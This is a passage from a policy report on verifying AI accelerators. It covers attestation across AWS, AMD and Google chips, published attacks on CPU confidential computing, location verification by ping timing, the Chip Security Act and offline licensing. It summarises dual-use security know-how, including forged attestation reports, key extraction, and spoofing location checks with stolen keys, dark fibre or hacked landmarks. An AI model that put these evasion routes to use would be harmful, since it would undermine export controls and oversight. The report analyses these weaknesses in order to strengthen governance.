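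As written, the top level doesn't require public source code. AWS has machine-checked proofs about its Nitro Isolation Engine, but so far it has only promised to let third parties inspect the code. AWS might therefore claim level 5 for this component, even though outsiders can see less of it than of a level 3 program.

The September 2026 version is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted. Laurie and colleagues describe an accelerator as generally having its own attestation and an encrypted, mutually authenticated channel to the protected area on the CPU, which is more than most makers document today.

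### An inspector with three reports

Suppose an inspector wants to know what is running on a Trn2 instance, an AMD Instinct MI455X and a TPU machine in Google's data centre. Everyone cooperates. The inspector sends each the nonce 7301 and gets back three signed reports.

The Trainium report is the easiest to check. Its signature traces back to AWS's public root certificate and shows that a Nitro hypervisor signed the report after the inspector sent 7301. The report gives the hash of the instance's software as 41. If the customer shares the recipe for the machine image, the inspector can build the image and confirm that its hash is 41 without asking AWS. But the same image should also produce 41 on an instance with no accelerator. The inspector has to trust AWS that the instance contains Trainium chips, that they run genuine firmware, and that the hypervisor reports accurately.

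The MI455X sends its own certificates and two measurements, 07 and 63. The inspector needs a root certificate from AMD to confirm that a particular AMD accelerator, with its own key, reported its own firmware. The Trainium report can't establish the equivalent for a Trainium chip. Without AMD's root certificate, the inspector can tell only that the holder of some key signed the MI455X report.

The inspector still wouldn't know whether 07 and 63 are good values. They could ask AMD, or buy an MI455X, install the official firmware and see which values it reports. They could also compare a hundred accelerators and investigate any that differ. These methods might show that the accelerator runs the firmware AMD distributes. The inspector would still have to trust AMD's account of what that firmware does and its assurance that nobody kept a copy of the accelerator's secret.

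Google could give an inspector the Titan chip's signed record of how the TPU's host started, but only Google's database identifies the key that signed it, and only Google has the reference values to check it against. Google could instead have Borg Prime check the record and send the inspector a signed verdict. That would be easier to read, but the signature would show only that Google approves of its own machine. Ironwood may be able to add a report from the TPU itself, but to check it the inspector would need a certificate and reference values that Google hasn't published.

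## Do the protections hold when the chip's owner is the adversary?

The inspector's three reports came from people who wanted to help. A governance function also has to work when the chip's owner wants to cheat and can open the server, attach equipment to it and spend months trying.

Confidential computing was designed for a customer who rents a machine and fears its operator or an intruder. That customer picks the software and wants the protection to work. When a regulator asks for evidence, though, one company may own the building, the server and the software in the confidential virtual machine, so perhaps nobody on site wants the protection to work.

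A dishonest owner also has a different aim from a dishonest cloud operator, who wants to read a customer's data. The owner can already read its own data, and wants a false report with a valid signature.

### What the makers promise about physical attack

AMD excludes physical attacks most plainly. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to researchers who had attached a device to a server's memory and learned encrypted secrets. AMD planned no fix, because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Four weeks earlier, its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) gave the same reason for leaving a similar attack unfixed. In conference slides, AMD does list "offline" attacks, such as removing a memory module and reading it elsewhere, among those SEV-SNP should prevent, but it doesn't promise protection against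 an owner who tampers with a running server.

Intel also puts physical access outside its threat model, according to SecurityWeek. Nvidia makes a broader claim on its developer site, describing a protected area that blocks infrastructure owners "or anyone with physical access to the servers". Its white paper on Hopper and Blackwell is more cautious and excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so a verifier should rely on the white paper.

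Google takes physical attacks more seriously than the others do. Titanium's threat list includes a technician who freezes a memory module and removes it, plugs a malicious device into a PCIe slot, connects a debugging tool or taps a network cable. But the list covers only rogue insiders and outsiders, not Google itself or a customer who owns the building.

AWS phrases its promise in terms of its own staff. None of the seven claims NCC Group reviewed mentions someone opening a server and attaching equipment.

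### How CPU protections have failed since 2024

These exclusions matter because many accelerators rely on the CPU beside them. Google's TPU 8tx and AMD's Helios rack both use EPYC processors. AMD's method for admitting an accelerator, SEV-TIO, builds on SEV-SNP, which researchers have broken repeatedly.

Several of the attacks tamper with the server's memory. In December 2024, the BadRAM attack made a memory module misreport its size with equipment that cost less than $10, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. AMD responded by adding a firmware check. The attestation report shows whether the check has finished, according to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*.

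Some of the same researchers then built Battering RAM, which uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the CPU and a memory module. They describe a $50 device that passes every check at start-up and later turns malicious (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). It works only with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail followed within weeks and worked on current DDR5 servers, using equipment that cost under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that in some cases it extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines.

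The newest interposer, DDRop, comes closest to what a cheating owner would want. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, list $159 of parts and say the device takes minutes to install, after which the attack runs entirely from software. On Intel's TDX, they started a virtual machine that could run any software they chose and obtained a valid report that described a trusted machine instead. Intel's stronger memory-protection mode did not prevent this. DDRop also interferes with protected machines on AMD processors, but they demonstrated the forged report only on Intel's.

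Other attacks need no interposer, only control of the host's software. AMD does promise that SEV-SNP protects against a hostile host, so these attacks defeat a protection it claims to offer. In February 2025, AMD disclosed that an administrator could load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions inside the CPU. StackWarp, described in AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, lets a hypervisor corrupt a protected machine while it runs. SecurityWeek reports that AMD rated it low in severity. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde misled AMD's security processor during start-up, then read and changed protected memory and forged reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates the disclosure to April 2026.

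Two more attacks followed in November. *Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, achieves much the same results as Fabricked through a separate flaw. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attack read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The test machine had a Zen 5 processor, the generation AMD pairs with its MI350P accelerator. *SKYFALL*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, leaks data from protected machines but does not forge reports.

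BadFuse is the attack with the worst consequences for governance. Shen and Qin used it to extract the secret behind an EPYC processor's attestation keys (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026).

| Attack | Made public | What failed | What the attacker needs | Equipment | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Dec 2024 | Memory integrity, attestation | Physical access, or administrator rights with some memory modules | Under $10 | Firmware fix |
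| Microcode flaw | Feb 2025 | Confidentiality, integrity | Administrator rights | None | Microcode and firmware fix |
| Battering RAM | Sept 2025 | Confidentiality, integrity | Physical access | $50 | No fix, out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Oct 2025 | Confidentiality, including attestation keys | Physical access | Under $1,000 | No fix, out of scope |
| StackWarp | Jan 2026 | Integrity | Control of the hypervisor | None | Fix |
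| Fabricked | Apr 2026 | Confidentiality, integrity, attestation | Control of the host's software | None | Fix |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | Attestation | Control of the host's software | None | No action |
| DDRop | Sept 2026 | Integrity; attestation on Intel | Brief physical access | $159 | AMD and Intel knew in advance; reply not documented |
| Mior | Nov 2026 | Confidentiality, integrity, attestation | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | A PCIe device, such as a graphics card | Firmware fix, partly still to come |
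| Skyfall | Nov 2026 | Confidentiality | Control of the hypervisor | None | Microcode fix, partly still to come |

### What firmware can mend

AMD has fixed most of the software attacks with new firmware or microcode. An owner who wants to cheat won't install a fix voluntarily, but a verifier can refuse any report that shows an older version. Until a fix for a published attack is available, however, the verifier has no safe version to require. AMD planned to give server makers the last part of the Mior fix only in December, a month after the researchers published, and those makers then have to prepare their own updates.

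AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD issued new firmware anyway, as an extra layer of defence.

The interposer attacks are harder to fix because they exploit the way the CPU encrypts memory. Suppose a program stores a usage total of 41 and later updates it to 63. If an interposer drops the update, the memory still holds the encrypted 41. The CPU decrypts it normally and cannot detect that it is out of date. Designers call the missing guarantee freshness. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that Intel and AMD left it out so that their encryption could cover the large memories of cloud servers.

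Adding freshness would almost certainly require a new CPU. The accelerator could stay as it is, so this counts as "needs a host or board change" on the readiness scale, though the owner would have to wait for someone to make a suitable CPU.

Some flaws cannot be patched because they are in code that is fixed at manufacture. BadFuse starts from one such flaw, in the boot code of AMD's Milan, the first EPYC generation with SEV-SNP. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 and relied on its attestation keys to contain it.

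Those keys depend on the firmware version. In simplified terms, the chip hashes its root secret 252 times to get the key for version 3 and 251 times for version 4. Version 4 can compute version 3's key by hashing its own key once more, but version 3 can't compute version 4's because the hash can't be reversed. An attacker who reinstalls flawed old firmware should therefore only be able to sign as that old version, which a verifier would notice. But Shen and Qin used old firmware to reach the root secret, from which they could compute the key for every version.

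AMD replied that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", since BadFuse depends on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This is a weak answer for a verifier, because an owner can reinstall the old firmware at any time, and the versioned keys were supposed to make that harmless.

### Why a stolen identity key does more damage than a stolen secret

In a test, Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected machine. Such a theft exposes one disk, whose owner can re-encrypt the data with a new key. A device identity key is different because it proves that everything else the chip reports is accurate, and the owner can't replace the fused secret behind it.

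In the toy example from the beginning, good firmware gives the value 65 and doctored firmware gives 68. An inspector sends the nonce 7301. An owner with the chip's key runs the doctored firmware, writes a report containing 7301 and 65, and signs it on an ordinary laptop. The nonce is fresh, the certificate is genuine and the value matches the manifest, so the inspector can't distinguish this report from an accurate one and has to doubt every other report from that chip.

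A stolen key can also sign reports for machines it never belonged to. TEE.fail used keys extracted from CPUs to run AI work on Nvidia GPUs without any of the protections described in the reports. If a verifier accepts a report from any genuine chip, one key could be enough to fake reports for a whole data centre. A verifier can limit this by keeping a register of chips and expecting a separate report from each. A stolen key then works for only one chip, so the owner has to extract a key from every machine it wants to hide.

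The main remedy is revocation. The maker or the verifier puts the chip's certificate on a list, and verifiers then reject the chip's reports. Nvidia runs an online service for this, and Google could remove a Titan from its database. AWS, however, tells anyone verifying its attestation documents to turn off the usual revocation check.

Revocation works only after someone discovers the theft, and an owner who has extracted its own chip's key has a strong incentive to hide it. A careless owner might be caught, for instance by using the same key in two places at once. When a whole generation of chips is suspect, as with Milan, a cautious verifier would stop accepting reports from any of them. Honest owners would then be unable to prove anything until they replaced their CPUs, so a regulator would be under some pressure to keep accepting the reports.

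### Are accelerators any safer than CPUs?

All these attacks target CPUs. An accelerator with its own root of trust has its own key, and stealing the CPU's key does not reveal it. There is also no room for an interposer between a TPU or an Instinct MI455X and its main memory, because both are in the same sealed package.

But the lack of published attacks on TPUs or Trainium is weak evidence that they are secure. Anyone can buy an EPYC server and take it apart, but until recently nobody outside Google or Amazon could do the same with a TPU or a Trainium chip. AMD also published part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, which helped one researcher find several flaws. Makers also reuse designs. Milan's flawed boot code is in a line of AMD workstation processors too, and it is not documented whether Instinct accelerators share any code with the affected CPUs.

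### The maker's data centre and the buyer's

De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest three ways an attacker might get physical access to a server: a rogue technician, tampering during delivery, or a government that compels access. KU Leuven (2025) gave similar examples for Battering RAM. In all of these examples, the server belongs to someone other than the attacker, but a buyer who wants to cheat already has physical access.

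The cost wouldn't deter an owner either. A Helios rack has four accelerators for each CPU, so an owner with 1,000 accelerators has 250 CPUs. If a device like DDRop could forge AMD's reports, fitting one to every CPU would take about $40,000 of parts, which is tiny compared with the price of the accelerators. The owner would also need technicians willing to install the devices and keep quiet, which may be a bigger obstacle. Attacks that need only software are more dangerous in this respect, because a few people could run them on every server at once.

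When a chip stays in its maker's data centre, guards and locked doors make an interposer much harder to install. That helps against a technician or a tenant, but not against Google or Amazon itself, since either company could produce a false report without opening a server. A regulator that suspected one of them would have to rely on inspections, business records and employees who might speak up.

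When a maker has sold its chips, it may be willing to help a regulator against the buyer. AMD, for example, can sign a fix or publish a list of revoked chips without the buyer's consent, and apart from the sale, it usually gains little from one buyer's cheating. But the buyer has the advantage of unsupervised time with the hardware.

TPUs on customers' premises combine the two situations. Google's server boards can signal when someone inserts or removes a connector. On a customer's site, that warning and the rest of Google's remote control depend on a network connection that the customer can unplug.

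## Could these chips prove where they are?

In the leading proposal for checking a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. The sooner the reply arrives, the closer the chip must be, because even an owner who can open the chip's server, tamper with its memory and reroute its network traffic cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

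Brass and Aarne argued for this timing method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They advised against relying on GPS, because its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. Timing is much less precise than GPS, but an export regulator mostly needs to know which country a chip is in.

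### From a delay to a distance

The landmark sends a nonce, as in attestation, and the chip replies with a value computed from the nonce and a secret key. If the round trip takes time t, the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

d ≤ v · t / 2

where v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The 2 is there because the signal goes out and back.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the round-trip time t is 12 milliseconds, the signal had 6 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within 1,200 km. But an owner might use a radio or laser link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second. That raises the limit to 1,800 km. No equipment can send a signal faster than light in a vacuum, so 1,800 km is the safer limit to use if the owner is determined to cheat.

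Brass and Aarne used real internet timings to show how the check might work for a chip sold to a company in Tokyo. A signal from a Tokyo data centre takes about 4.7 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka and therefore outside China. A signal from Shanghai takes about 24 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 4,848 km. This doesn't prove that the chip is in China, but it gives the regulator a reason to investigate.

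The Tokyo chip passes this test only at fibre speed. At vacuum speed its limit is 1,400 km, far enough to include part of north-eastern China. Brass and Aarne found that using vacuum speed would often fail chips that were in the right place, perhaps more than half the time. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, which describes later exercises with their method, also reports frequent false alarms. A landmark in Tokyo itself would probably solve the problem for this chip.

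Slow replies often have innocent causes. Brass and Aarne give the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. At fibre speed, a signal could travel 35,600 km and back in 356 milliseconds, and no two places on Earth are that far apart. An owner can also add delay on purpose. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is very weak evidence of where it is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this "one-sided evidence". The burden of proof has to fall on the owner, so if a chip can't answer quickly enough, its owner has not shown that it is in a permitted place.

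### Why the chip has to answer quickly

The landmark's timing includes the chip's preparation of its reply, so each millisecond of preparation adds 100 km to the distance limit if signals are assumed to travel at fibre speed, or 150 km at the speed of light in a vacuum.

The obvious reply is a signature from the device identity key, but security processors are usually small and slow. If a signature took 100 milliseconds, it would add 10,000 km to the chip's maximum possible distance, a quarter of the way round the Earth. No maker of AI accelerators appears to publish its signing times, so it is unclear how large the problem is for any of these chips.

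The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but only if no owner can make the chip sign faster. An owner who cut signing from 100 milliseconds to 90 by raising the security processor's clock speed could make the chip appear 1,000 km closer than it is.

It is safer to keep the signature out of the timed part:

1. The chip and the landmark agree on a shared secret key. This can take as long as it likes.
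2. The landmark sends a nonce and starts its clock.
3. The chip computes a short tag from the nonce and the shared key, and returns it at once.
4. The landmark stops its clock and checks the tag.
5. The chip signs a record of the whole exchange with its identity key and sends the signature.

With the toy hash from earlier, a shared key of 14 and a nonce of 7301 join to make 147301, which leaves a remainder of 55 when divided by 97. The chip returns 55, and the landmark checks it by doing the same calculation. A real tag takes far less computation than a signature, so even a modest processor should compute one in well under a millisecond. The signature in step 5 then shows that the shared key belongs to a genuine chip and lets others check that the chip took part, though they still have to trust the landmark's clock.

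The accelerator's own security processor has to produce the tag. If the host's CPU obtains the shared key, the host can answer without the accelerator.

### Is the accelerator still in the server?

In most servers, the accelerator has no internet connection of its own, so the host has to carry its messages. An undated outline of how to build such a system, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics. In its design, the host's CPU runs the protocol, but the accelerator signs the messages and the CPU only relays them.

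A company in Malaysia could remove the accelerators from its servers, ship them to a buyer 2,000 km away, and leave the servers running. The servers would still pass every check if the key were in the server, perhaps in a Trusted Platform Module. If the key were in the accelerator, the server would have to forward each nonce to the buyer and wait for the reply. That would add at least 20 milliseconds by fibre, or 13 at the speed of light in a vacuum, and the company would fail the check.

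Smugglers have allegedly used a similar trick on human inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors say the men set up non-working replicas with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers after the real servers had gone to China. A non-working replica couldn't respond to a nonce, but a real server with its accelerators missing could pass a check that locates only the host.

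Locating the host may still be worthwhile. TPUs and Trainium chips run in systems their makers designed around them, so a buyer who received only the chips would need substitutes for the host, the board and much of the software. Smuggling the whole server would probably be easier, and a host check would catch that.

For accelerators with no usable key, researchers have tried physical fingerprints, which use tiny manufacturing differences to tell one chip from another. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* combines a fingerprint with network timing to locate rented GPUs. But the method needs the host's cooperation, since a host can refuse to run the test. It might suit Trainium, although it was designed for GPUs.

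### What a cheating owner can try

Many location schemes estimate a position by combining timings from several landmarks. They are more precise than a simple limit but easier to mislead. The outline informed by academics cites experiments that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks. Brass and Aarne cite an experiment in which attackers selectively added delays, moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, and had a 74% chance of avoiding detection.

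Owners can also shorten delays by leasing "dark fibre", a private cable that avoids the detours and queues of the public internet. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Such a line defeats location estimates based on usual internet speeds, but not limits based on the speed of light in fibre, which its signals can't exceed.

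Close to a border, however, that limit becomes very hard to meet. A reply can rule out a place 100 km from the landmark only if it arrives within 1 millisecond at fibre speed, or 0.67 milliseconds at vacuum speed, including the time the chip needs to compute it. The Gdańsk chip would need a landmark in the same city, and perhaps in the same building. For sites like this, the outline suggests adding digitally signed satellite signals, which would require the owner to install an antenna.

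An attacker could also hack the landmarks. According to research that Brass and Aarne cite, someone who controls a third of them can shift a location estimate by about 700 km. An owner who has extracted the chip's key can also put it in a laptop next to the landmark and answer quickly enough to pass the check. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose fingerprints as a remedy for stolen keys. Their method correctly recognized up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, which is encouraging, but the tests involved far fewer chips than a fleet of thousands.

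Finally, the owner can switch the chip off. Avellar and Grunewald note that nobody can use signal delay to check a chip's location while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so a chip could go missing before its first check. A register of chips would help, because the regulator could use it to see which chips should have started responding to checks by now.

If someone removes the location firmware by reinstalling an older version, the chip stops answering location checks, which counts as failing them. Anti-rollback protection therefore matters less here than it would for a licence check, unless the older firmware also lets the owner steal the key.

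### How ready each maker's chips are

To prove its location this way, a chip needs a secret key that the owner can't extract, a way to reply within about a millisecond, a firm link between the key and the accelerator itself, and nearby landmarks.

The landmarks don't depend on who made the chip, and they cost very little compared with the value of the chips. Brass and Aarne think several dozen could cover the world well enough to detect smuggling, with each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network would cost more, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware.

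The table rates the other three requirements, separately for the host and the accelerator.

| Accelerator | Locating the host | Locating the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Needs firmware | Needs firmware. A prototype exists for the H100. |
| Google Ironwood and TPU 8t | Needs firmware, using Titan's key | Needs firmware, if the chip has the identity key that its other features imply |
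| Earlier TPUs | Needs firmware, using Titan's key | Not documented |
| Amazon Trainium | Needs firmware. Trn2 instances already return signed nonces. | Not documented |
| AMD MI455X | Needs firmware | Needs firmware |
| AMD MI350 series | Needs firmware | Needs firmware, though one key may cover a board of eight |
| AMD MI300 | Needs firmware | Not documented |
| Huawei Ascend | Needs firmware, using Kunpeng's key | Needs firmware, for the unnamed generations with DICE |
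| Intel Gaudi | Needs firmware | Needs firmware. The chip can already return a signed nonce. |
| Graphcore GC200 | Needs firmware, if the server has a security chip | Needs a host or board change |
| Cerebras and Groq | Needs a host or board change at most | Not documented |

The "needs firmware" ratings assume that each security processor can compute a tag quickly and that the maker's firmware can give it a direct enough route to the network. Public documents don't show whether either assumption is true for any of these chips. An outside verifier would also need the missing certificates for Google's, AMD's and Huawei's accelerators.

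Brass and Aarne thought in 2024 that a firmware update could probably add location checks to Nvidia's and AMD's existing chips. They had little evidence on AMD and could say only that its accelerators likely had a suitable security processor. AMD has since documented one, along with a device identity on its newer chips, so their guess now looks more plausible.

Avellar and Grunewald count delay-based checks among the methods that regulators could introduce in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates the checks as highly feasible, but puts the time required at two to four years and calls their precision relatively low.

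### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia is the only maker known to be turning this method into a product. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an opt-in tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country each chip is in. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location checks that time messages between a chip and Nvidia's servers, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips.

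An opt-in tool suits a company that wants to track its own hardware, but a smuggler would not install it. A regulator would also have to rely on Nvidia, which makes the chips and runs the servers. Nvidia has not publicly explained how well the software resists an owner's attempts to deceive it.

Google may have had something similar for longer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its TPUs across its data centres to guard against theft. It is unclear whether any such system times replies or could follow a TPU to a customer's building. AMD and Amazon do not appear to have announced an equivalent.

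### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress could make location checks a condition of export. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version. As first written, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before it left the country.

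The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House passed its defence bill in July while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). It is unclear whether the House bill included the amendment. In November, senators were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for their own defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Negotiators expected to release a final text in December. The act is not yet law.

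Huizenga's text, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products sent abroad. The mechanism must show whether a product has gone illegally to a destination of concern, which means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other that Commerce names. Commerce can choose among four kinds:

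- periodic inspections or stocktakes at the approved site;
- periodic statements from a US-based or otherwise reliable company that it can account for all its chips, on condition that the US company keeps secure control of them;
- location checks by ping, using a trusted landmark and secure software or firmware;
- anything else that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

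The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. In practice, this limits the ping option to chips that already have suitable parts. A chip without a usable key could still comply through inspections or company statements.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains that the Act's deadlines have doubled since 2025 and that "periodic" inspections give cheaters time to prepare unless some are unannounced. The Act allows but does not require the Commerce Department to record where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman thinks the department should keep these records because a future treaty might depend on them.

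### Would the act cover TPUs, Trainium and Instinct?

The amendment almost certainly covers these chips, because none of the export-control categories it uses names a maker. It applies to data-centre products in categories 3A090 (advanced chips), 4A090 (computers that contain them) and 5A002.z (comparably powerful products with encryption features), and to anything functionally equivalent.

Whether a chip falls in category 3A090 depends mainly on its speed. Under the October 2023 rules, a chip's score is roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Any chip that scores 4,800 or more is in the category. Ironwood performs about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores nearly 37,000. Trainium2 scores about 10,000 and AMD's MI300X about 21,000.

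The amendment exempts processors "that are not graphics processing units or similar products". A TPU is not a graphics processor, but it would be hard to argue that it isn't a similar product, since both do the same work in data centers.

The act would affect the three makers differently. It applies only to chips outside the United States. When Google or Amazon installs chips in its own data centres abroad, it could probably comply by providing a periodic statement, without sending a ping. With an Instinct accelerator, the buyer would usually have to provide the statement, and a foreign buyer might not qualify. Google and Amazon will face the same difficulty as they sell to customers who run the chips themselves. Compliance would therefore be hardest for the chips that their makers can least easily monitor.

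### Arguments for and against a mandate

Supporters of location checks point to smuggling. Foster, a physicist who once designed chips, told Reuters that there were credible reports, some of them not public, of smuggling on a large scale (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*). Supporters also see a benefit for honest buyers, since the 2025 bill suggests that reliable checks could allow looser export rules and larger shipments to friendly countries.

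The main dispute is whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia itself has called software checks "technically feasible to develop". Foster says Nvidia's staff went further in private and told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

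A prototype of location verification exists and a product is in development, so "untested" is a fairer description than "infeasible", at least for a large fleet whose owners want to cheat. "Untested" fits AMD, Google and Amazon chips even better, because the public demonstrations used Nvidia's.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that location features would give attackers a new way into the chips. Any new firmware carries some of this risk, but a program that only returns a tag is a fairly small target. The risk would be much greater if a failed check could shut the chip down.

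A mandate could also make some foreign buyers trust American chipmakers less. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator, in its complaint about Nvidia's H20, cited claims by US experts that the company's chips had location tracking and remote shutdown. A promise that a chip reports only its distance from an American server may not reassure a foreign buyer much. Under a treaty, each government could run its own landmarks and trust its own clocks, but it would not necessarily trust the maker's keys.

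## Could these chips refuse to run without a valid licence?

A licence check would make a chip stop working unless its owner kept obtaining permission to use it. Researchers call this offline licensing. It would enforce a rule directly, whereas a location check only gives a regulator information to act on. The chip doesn't need a connection to the regulator, only a signed file that the owner can receive by email and carry in on a memory stick.

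*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running if its firmware was out of date or its operating licence had lapsed. Three months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) set out a simpler version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update.

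### A licence that counts down

Petrie's licence is a small file containing the chip's number, the licence's number, and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's circuits). The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last nearly eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

Suppose a regulator issues licence 8 to chip 12, with an allowance of 100 units.

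1. Chip 12 starts up and completes secure boot. Its firmware looks for a licence in local memory.
2. The firmware checks the regulator's signature, using a public key that is part of the firmware itself. It also checks that the licence names chip 12, that 8 is higher than the last licence number it accepted, and that the allowance is plausible.
3. The firmware records that it has used licence 8, then sets its meter to 100.
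4. The meter counts down as the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for licence 9. If there isn't one, it refuses to compute until the owner supplies it.

The regulator stops a chip by not issuing the next licence, rather than by sending an "off" command. If the power fails with 60 units left on the meter, the owner loses them, because the chip already counts licence 8 as used.

A chip could also slow down instead of halting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. That is gentler on an owner whose licence is late, but someone with 100,000 unlicensed chips would still have the equivalent of 1,000 licensed ones.

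### What fails when a part is missing

| Part | What an owner could do without it |
|---|---|
| Secure boot that nobody can switch off | Load firmware that has no licence check |
| Anti-rollback | Reinstall the maker's older firmware, from before the check |
| Device identity | Use one licence on thousands of chips |
| Counter that survives power loss | Use the same licence again after every restart |
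| Firmware that can stop or slow the chip | Carry on after the allowance runs out |

Anti-rollback matters more here than for location checks, because a smuggler doesn't need the chip to answer anyone, only to compute.

For the licence check alone, the chip's identity doesn't have to be secret. It can be any unique number that nobody can change. This is an advantage over location checks, because an owner who extracted every secret in the chip still couldn't write a licence without the regulator's private key, which is never on the chip. The chip does need a secret identity key if the regulator wants remote proof that the chip runs the licensing firmware, or that its owner is using up old licences rather than hoarding them. An owner who stole that key could fake both kinds of proof.

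A chip with secure boot can already enforce a licence crudely, by refusing to start. To stop a job midway, firmware must control something the owner's software can't override, such as the clock. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) notes that GPUs normally have circuits for changing clock speeds. In the paper's simulation of an Nvidia A100, slowing the clock of the chip's internal network to an eighth of its speed reduced performance on the calculations for reading a prompt by 87%.

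The meter needs protection too. Ansari warns that the performance counters in current GPUs are meant for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling any remaining allowance if they disagree. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists other quantities a chip could measure, including energy, memory traffic and arithmetic operations.

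### A counter that survives power loss

The counter is the least publicly documented part. If the chip stores the last-used licence number in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy that memory before using licence 8 and restore the copy afterwards. The firmware then finds 7 as the last number used and accepts licence 8 again. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the old record also has a valid signature.

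The chip therefore needs memory that can only change in one direction, like the fuses many chips use to prevent rollback. Petrie suggests using spare fuse bits, but thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence uses one bit, five years of weekly licences need about 260 bits, and monthly licences need 60. Longer licences use fewer fuses, but with monthly licences, a regulator who wanted to stop the chips might have to wait a month for the last one to run out.

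A clock would let licences expire on a fixed date even if the chip was off, which would also prevent owners from hoarding them. But a clock needs its own power supply, and an owner could cut that power or set the time back. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an outline of tamper-resistant governance hardware, therefore calls for a real-time clock with tamper detection. No maker appears to document such a clock in an accelerator.

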